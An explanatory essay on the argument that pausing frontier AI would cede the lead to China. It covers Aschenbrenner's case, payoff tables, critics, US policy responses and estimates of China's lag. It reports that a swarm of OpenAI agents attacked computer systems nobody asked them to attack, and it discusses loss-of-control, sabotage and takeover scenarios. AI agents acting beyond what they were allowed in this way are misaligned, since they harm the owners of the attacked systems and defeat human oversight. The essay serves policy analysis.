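# The argument that pausing AI would hand the lead to China

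## What is Aschenbrenner's argument, and does it rule out a pause?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A pause is a halt to that work. It is unilateral when one country stops alone and mutual when rivals stop together. The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked developers in an open letter to go six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed. In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly backs it.

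*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history along with the usual objection. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In short, the China argument is that the United States should not pause, because China would continue and take the lead. The lead here is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

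As worded, the reply covers only a halt by the United States alone. Rejecting a mutual pause too requires a further reason to think that China would refuse it or cheat. The reply also doesn't settle whether to pace AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and defines it as slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

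A much fuller case appeared in June 2024. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI safety researcher who later ran an AI hedge fund, which lost most of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, would arrive by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then take over AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expected this intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence before 2030. He also expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that these dates rest on assumptions that need more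 scrutiny. But the argument about China depends less on the dates than on the speed of the step from AGI to superintelligence, so it would be much the same if every date were five years later.

### The argument step by step

In "The Free World Must Prevail", the central chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, and that a country that set them to work on weapons could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead wins wars. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, had dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers. But the coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, which he treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted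 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

He also claims that the edge would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. An edge large enough to defeat any rival, including a nuclear one, is a decisive advantage.

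The comparison with Iraq is weaker than it seems. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is no evidence that a technological lead can overcome a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a deterrent even from superintelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The length of the lead also matters. Fitting a century of progress into under a decade is a speed-up of a little more than tenfold. At that rate, a lead of two or three years does match the 20 or 30 that separated the coalition from Iraq, but a lead of two months is equivalent to only about two years. Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive, but he makes this depend on a rapid intelligence explosion and on capabilities such as superhuman hacking that could disable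 an older military. His later case against treaties depends on this claim about months.

Aschenbrenner next argues that China could compete. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, and he expected Western labs to stay well ahead by default. But he thought that once China's leaders took AGI seriously, they could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse value for money than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest data centres, and in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought America's lead in algorithms might in a few years be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred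 times larger, but that the labs' security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms. Worse, Chinese agents could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them to start an intelligence explosion.

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is a forecast of what China would do once it recognized the importance of AI, as he acknowledges. Its implications for a pause are less clear than he suggests. If American secrets leak as easily as he says, racing ahead also speeds up China's progress, and the remedy is better security, whether or not the labs slow down.

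Aschenbrenner argues that second place would be so bad because a victory for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could be permanent. Past dictatorships have ended through coups, revolts or the dictator's death. He argues that superintelligence could remove most of the ways they end, because robot police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly, and near-perfect lie detection would find dissenters before they acted. He admits that he does not know the party's intentions, and bases his case on its record and on how tempting such power would be. This step matters more to his argument than its length in the essay suggests, because even a modest chance of a permanent Chinese victory can outweigh a large risk from going fast.

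People who cite the essay against a slowdown tend to leave out its last step. Aschenbrenner thinks the intelligence explosion will be dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Getting through it safely may require the leader to slow down at critical moments. It might, for example, delay for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The leader can do this and stay ahead only if its lead is long enough. A United States that was two years ahead could delay for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same delay would put it four months behind, and Aschenbrenner predicts that with so short a lead it would race on, "no holds barred".

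### Why he calls a safety treaty "fanciful"

A mutual slowdown would avoid the problem, since nobody would lose ground. Aschenbrenner answers that governments will take the danger of superintelligence seriously only once they believe in superintelligence, and by then they will also believe that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. Believing in superintelligence would therefore make both a treaty and cheating on it attractive. He calls the cheating "breakout", which means leaving an agreement, or breaking it in secret, to reach a decisive advantage before the others can respond.

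In a footnote, Aschenbrenner argues that the arms cuts of the 1980s were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads. If the Soviet Union had cheated and built more, the United States could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained it very little. Disarming to almost nothing would be less stable, because in a world with no nuclear weapons, whoever secretly built the first few would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Fast technological change can also make disarmament destabilizing, and he cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example. An AI treaty would combine both problems if a lead of months were decisive.

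The footnote's reasoning is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the word "fanciful" suggests. Its test is whether a crash programme could overturn the balance before the other side noticed and caught up. That depends on how close to an intelligence explosion the parties stop. A cheater may need only weeks if they halt on the edge of one, but if they halt well short, it would have to build for a long time, probably in very large data centres, and the other side could restart its own programme in the meantime. So by Aschenbrenner's own test, an early pause should be more stable than a late one. He also limits his claim to tight races and to "the early phase around superintelligence", and he considers the odds of a good enough agreement slim but not zero.

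Aschenbrenner proposes a treaty of his own, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. It should then offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that it will not interfere in their affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and against the spread of dangerous systems. He expects them to accept because they would know they had lost. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, backed by American power.

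Aschenbrenner directly discusses a pause only in "Parting Thoughts", the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He dismisses calls to pause AI indefinitely and writes that because America must lead, "we can't simply 'pause'". Taken with the rest of the essay, this rules out an indefinite halt, and a unilateral one while the race is close. It leaves room for a country to delay if it is far enough ahead to keep its lead, and for an international regime once the contest is over. He wants America to secure its lead before slowing down, which is different from claiming that any slowdown loses the race. He does not claim that regulation in general loses it either, and says little on the subject beyond a remark that "unreasonable regulation and delay" could let a less careful China overtake.

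### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to set out whether a mutual pause can hold. Each table below shows how much each choice is worth to one country, depending on what its rival does. The numbers are only illustrative.

If winning the race is the best thing that can happen:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
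| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 from joint restraint, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

Now suppose that each country fears losing control of what it builds, so much that it would rather nobody built it:

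| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Only the left-hand column has changed, and the best choice now depends on what the rival is likely to do. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when *p* is above one half, so a country that thinks its rival more likely than not to keep the bargain should keep it too. Theorists call this a trust dilemma, and here inspections and signals of intent do help, because they raise *p*.

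### The reply that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that Aschenbrenner's own premises imply that the second table is the right one. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage and that governments are rational and know this, then consider what a race would look like.

Racing China to superintelligence would risk war. If an American project could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack it before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and think none of them helps the case for racing. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or China might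 hold back because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that no time is left for safety. This is a central problem for the plan to build a comfortable lead and use some of it for safety, because on these premises a larger lead gives China a stronger reason to strike. Chinese espionage could shrink the lead, but preventing it would make an attack more tempting.

Loss of control also becomes more likely. An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump very fast, because rivals would have time to match a gradual improvement. But a fast jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Finally, a system able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opposition. Whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, could stage a coup, so winning might end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

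Aschenbrenner concedes much of this in his essay. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, sees a real chance that the last stage plays out during a world war, and offers his deal partly so that China will not attempt sabotage at the end. He could also draw on Rendall and colleagues, who are critics of racing but list reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over it: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, cyberattacks may not be enough, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. They still think a government might risk it if a rival's intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

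His better answer is that all these dangers are reasons to avoid a race, but a country whose rival is racing can no longer avoid one. Katzke and Futerman grant this in an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds it if Washington abstains, and considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government bent on survival will build it, because building carries the lower risk.

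The disagreement is about how likely the other side is to hold back, and how likely it needs to be. Katzke and Futerman argue that the required level is low. In their table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0 (reading the off-diagonal cells so that they match the text). By the same calculation as before, holding back pays once the rival has more than about an 11% chance of doing the same. Checks on an agreement could then be far from perfect. But the figure is this low because they treat restraint alone as hardly worse than a mutual race, and the breakout argument is about what happens to a country that restrains itself alone. Replacing the 1 in the second table above with −10, to represent a country that keeps its word and ends up under permanent foreign rule, raises the required chance from 50% to 92%. Aschenbrenner has to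 believe something like this. He may be right, but he does not show it, and he gives no estimate of how often China would cheat or how soon anyone would notice.

A more detailed model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of a lead, but less to his idea of a deal. Roussel and colleagues let two countries differ in strength, treat a pause as full caution during which a country can still win, and assume a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control if a racing country wins. With a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause between equals can hold only if catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if it would be about 8.9 times as bad. The incentive to race is strongest near parity, much as Aschenbrenner warned. If one country has a 90% chance of winning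 a race run on equal terms, it should pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good, although pausing cuts its chance of winning to 67%.

The country behind, by contrast, will keep racing against a paused leader until the loss from a catastrophe is about 3.7 times the value of the prize, because the pause is its only chance to catch up. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan, in which China negotiates because it knows it is losing. Sharing the benefits, as he proposed, does help, since the threshold falls to about 2.3 times if the loser keeps 30% of the prize. The model allows only one round of play and leaves out threats of force, so it can indicate at most the direction of these effects.

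A country that had the lead might not be willing to use it to delay. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would come in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when, on his account, each month of lead is worth more than ever before and so is hardest to give up. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumes an American government that wants a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, on the essay's first premise, could destroy China's deterrent at will.

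Lifland (2026) would reverse the order in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If so, even the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner called healthy would run out before the work was done.

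## How do officials and security writers in Washington use the argument?

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the kind of government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted, though this doesn't show that he inspired it. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, for the supplies the project would need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

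The recommendation doesn't mention a pause or regulation, but racing to AGI would rule out a pause. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Yet the two steps they spelled out for Congress deal with contracts and supplies, not with keeping such a system under control.

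Four months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that a project like this would backfire because it would give China reason to attack. Three people with good connections in Washington wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a rival to begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, to consider bombing the project's data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, but the threat is to wreck the project before anyone can finish it rather than to take revenge after an attack.

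Katzke and Futerman had used the same danger to argue for cooperation, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not go that far. They oppose a sprint, but they also reject a moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and because without verification (ways for each party to check that the other is keeping an agreement) each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rather deter bids for dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in ordinary ways, such as making more AI chips at home. But if their deterrent worked, neither country could safely rush to build superintelligence. The threat of sabotage would in effect limit the pace of AI, as inspectors would under a moratorium, and it would also depend on each side knowing roughly how far the other has got.

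### Vance on regulation and on a pause

The Trump administration took up the race mainly as an argument against regulation. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and told European governments not to work with them. He did not discuss a pause, and his case against regulation depended little on China. He argued that heavy rules would protect established companies and cripple a promising technology, an objection that would apply equally if the United States had no rival.

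Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in an interview whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans could then find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Here Vance applied the China argument to a pause, and he put it as an open question. A pause that China joined and the United States could check would address the worry he described to Douthat, but not his objection in Paris. Quoting the two statements as one position makes him sound more firmly opposed to a pause than he was.

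Members of Congress, too, used the race mostly as a reason to avoid regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Congress eventually dropped the ban. Abiri shows that the companies had been making similar arguments. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could harm national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which has long supported some safety rules, urged the government to find and remove barriers to rapid deployment.

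### What the AI Action Plan uses the race to justify

The administration set out its policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In the epigraph, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). *America's AI Action Plan* compares the contest to the space race in its introduction, and says the United States should win because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

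These stakes are much lower than the permanent defeat that Aschenbrenner feared. A country that falls behind in market share and technical standards loses money and influence, but it can try to win them back. So although the plan's language is as warlike as anything in *Situational Awareness*, its stated reason for racing is a weaker argument against a delay of a few months.

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the first is about removing rules. The White House tells federal agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, began under President Biden. It also tells agencies to take a state's AI rules into account when they hand out AI-related money. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the researchers who annotated the plan in CNAS's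 *Noteworthy* (2025), saw this as an attempt to get by other means what the failed ban on state regulation would have achieved. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that works on defence.)

The second pillar is meant to speed up the building of data centres, chip factories and power stations through quicker environmental permits and the use of federal land. The White House notes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The third pillar is meant to promote exports of American chips, models and applications to allies, and to tighten enforcement of export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some other measures have no obvious connection with the race, such as deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change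 from the government's guidance on AI risk.

The plan does contain a fair amount on safety. The White House admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which can make their behaviour hard to predict. People who want a pause often start from the same fact. In response, the administration plans to fund research on understanding and controlling models, develop better tests, prepare for accidents, and help AI companies protect their secrets from spies. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, also lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures. None of these measures requires a company to pass a safety test before it trains or releases a model.

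The plan also doesn't discuss a pause, by the United States alone or together with China. It opposes "onerous" regulation but accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It is unclear how much regulation this allows, and several readers who shared the goal of staying ahead wanted more oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised parts of the plan for increasing oversight while keeping America's lead. Opposing a pause is evidently compatible with supporting more oversight. The American Enterprise Institute had objected that a unilateral moratorium would help China, and its article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that some risks may need more federal involvement. One of the gaps it names is that even the developers of advanced models do not fully understand how those models work.

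Janet Egan of CNAS argued that safety helps to preserve the lead. A few major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and she thought a large AI accident could similarly destroy public trust and stall American innovation. She also welcomed the government's offer to help companies guard their models, but added that mandatory security requirements might eventually be necessary. A rule that keeps China from stealing a model's weights may slow the company down and still extend the American lead, so the slogan that regulation loses the race may not hold for such rules.

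### The request to slow down in September 2026

The officials had mostly been arguing with outside critics until 12 September 2026, when Amodei, the head of a leading American lab, asked for a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

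His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
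3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signalled their agreement, but Trump did not (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he was open to unspecified "guardrails" and thought that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. A day later he called the danger "a hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was less dismissive and wanted some safety measures, provided America kept its edge over China.

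Trump's answer, "whoever wins AI wins," is strongest against the second step of Amodei's proposal, in which the democracies slow down and China does not. It is weaker against outside evaluators, who need not slow a company much, and against the third step, which would slow China too. Trump could have replied that the third step was unrealistic, but he would then have needed to address verification, which his answer leaves out.

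The investor David Sacks objected for a different reason. He had been Trump's AI "czar" and had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, and by September 2026 he co-chaired a White House advisory council on science and technology. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. If the labs found their own unreleased models frightening, he wrote, they should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending" they needed "anyone else's permission", and he said he would support that decision. He also suggested that they were really worried about being sued after a serious cyberattack.

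Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with the China argument, though he may be right about the companies' motives. If slowing down hands the lead to China, it does so whether the labs slow down by choice or because the law requires it. If Sacks believed that any slowdown loses the race, he should have urged the labs to keep going, rather than just opposing regulation. He also didn't address why the labs had asked for help. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, and the companies may not be legally free to agree to slow down together.

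Within about two weeks the administration had shifted its position slightly. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", a term the White House now uses for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House therefore accepted some of the oversight in Amodei's first step but left out the slowdown.

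### Amodei's speed limit and his condition for a pause

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law in which Congress would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on AI that builds AI and some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help make the next one, and he suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. For now Anthropic will wait only 14 days, and it is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. A company that produced two such models a year would spend four to six months of the year under the longer wait, but its researchers could keep using older models, so the slowdown would be smaller than those figures suggest. Anthropic's much shorter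 wait probably shows how much a company thinks it can give up while its competitors are free to continue.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. He had already given the first reason in 2023, when he told Congress that an American pause would only hand the power of AI to adversaries. Abiri cites this statement as an example of how the race discourages restraint.

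In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He again warned against a delay by the United States alone. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because his second and third reasons, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, count against a global freeze as much as against an American one. If he would accept the freeze anyway, then fear of China must be his main reason for opposing a pause, and he disagrees with people who want a mutual one mainly about whether anyone can verify it. He also runs a company that a unilateral pause would badly hurt.

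Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as he had the first plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That charge is a reason to examine closely who would gain from each rule, but it has no bearing on whether China would overtake a country that adopted the rules.

### Does removing rules make the country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that Washington has the relation between regulation and security backwards. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He says this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

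On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, deregulation gives only a short advantage. This is a fair point against giving up lasting safeguards for a temporary gain in speed, but it is less helpful to the case for a pause. A gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months behind China is, and if the lead is that fragile, a unilateral pause would quickly erase it.

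His case on the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he compares AI with the car industry, which survived environmental standards and went on to produce Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. It shows that rules don't have to ruin an industry, but it can't show how much a particular test or waiting period would slow a frontier lab.

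His third and best point is that some dangers do not depend on who is ahead. If an American model helps a small group make a biological weapon, Americans are in danger even if the best Chinese model is two years behind. The same is true of a model that its developer cannot control. A safeguard against either danger protects the country directly, so the race is a reason to drop it only if it slows development a great deal, and officials who invoke the race rarely estimate by how much it would. Abiri sees a similar habit in Beijing, where regulators removed a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. If each government cites the other as a reason to go without safeguards, both end up less safe.

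The administration's best answer is that it still takes safety measures. AI is changing quickly, and rules written at "this early stage", as the Action Plan puts it, may burden companies without addressing the dangers that matter. The government can meanwhile pay for safety research, test models, and step in when it sees a specific threat. In June 2026, as Garekar recounts, the White House barred Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Officials were evidently willing to hold back some of the best American models briefly without concluding that China would win.

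That episode is also awkward for them. The White House had to use export control law because the United States had no law on AI safety. In the same month, Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. A government that plans to intervene case by case needs to know what companies are building, preferably before they finish it, and voluntary review may not tell it. The administration's answer is a reasonable defence of having few rules, but it supports at least requiring companies to disclose what they are building. It also doesn't answer Vance's question to Douthat, since the June ban stopped people from using finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next ones.

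## How far behind is China, and is it racing?

The argument that a pause would hand China the lead assumes that America's lead is short enough for a pause to use up and that China is pursuing the same goal. Researchers have measured the lead many times, and their results range from a little over one month to about a year. It is harder to determine whether China is racing, because that depends on what Chinese leaders and companies intend.

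### The size of the lead

In September 2026, Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead, as Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes its own estimates. It gives models the same questions, uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, and then finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. By this method, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

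The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the results DeepSeek published, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that were not public, and V4 did worse on those.

The same problem came up with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, compared two popular indices. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and short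 coding problems, which suit K3, and the index doesn't account for how hard each test is. The Epoch index does, in much the same way as CAISI. If current trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the Epoch index.

Some of the most quoted figures for the gap are percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every model. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on advanced school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language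 they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. User votes also make the models look close. The March Arena ratings in Stanford HAI (2026) imply that people preferred the answers of Anthropic's best model to those of Alibaba's only about 58% of the time.

K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, one of the routes by which Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the flaws.

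These comparisons also count from a model's release date, but American labs use their models before then. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. scaling01 suspects the labs were holding back stronger models when K3 appeared, and thinks longer safety testing in America might add another month to the real gap.

I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, but six months is a reasonable middle estimate. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. K3 brought the gap close to the bottom of that range.

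### What a pause would cost

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago American models were as good as China's best are now. For a pause, the relevant figure is how long Chinese labs would need to reach the level at which American labs stopped. scaling01's trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach the level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, and the slower trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches it in March 2027. If American labs had halted in mid-July with Mythos Preview as their best model, Chinese labs would have taken between five and eight months to catch up on these trends.

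Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want a halt, give a similar estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and they use the figure to argue that a halt must include China. So they accept the China argument against a long pause by the United States alone.

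A simple formula shows what the cost depends on. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

remaining lead = *L* − *rP*

Here *L* is the lead in months, *P* is the length of the pause in months, and *r* is the follower's speed during the pause relative to its normal speed. The formula assumes that both countries normally progress at the same rate. For a six-month pause it gives:

| Lead at the start | Left if *r* = 1 | Left if *r* = 0.5 |
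|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |

A six-month pause would erase a six-month lead if China kept working at full speed. If China slowed to half speed, half the lead would remain, and the pause could last a year before China caught up. Even if Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all work, each wait would shorten the lead by at most two or three months.

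The bottom row is Aschenbrenner's example of a delay that America's lead would allow. Amodei used the same numbers when he spoke to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and proposed using export controls to widen the lead before slowing down. With a six-month lead, the example works only if *r* is well below 1.

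The formula's main weakness is that it treats every month as equal. If AI takes over most AI research, as Aschenbrenner expected, a follower that reaches that stage could speed up sharply while the leader is paused, and *r* would rise above 1. The calculation is therefore more reliable for a pause now than for one during an intelligence explosion.

### What slows the follower

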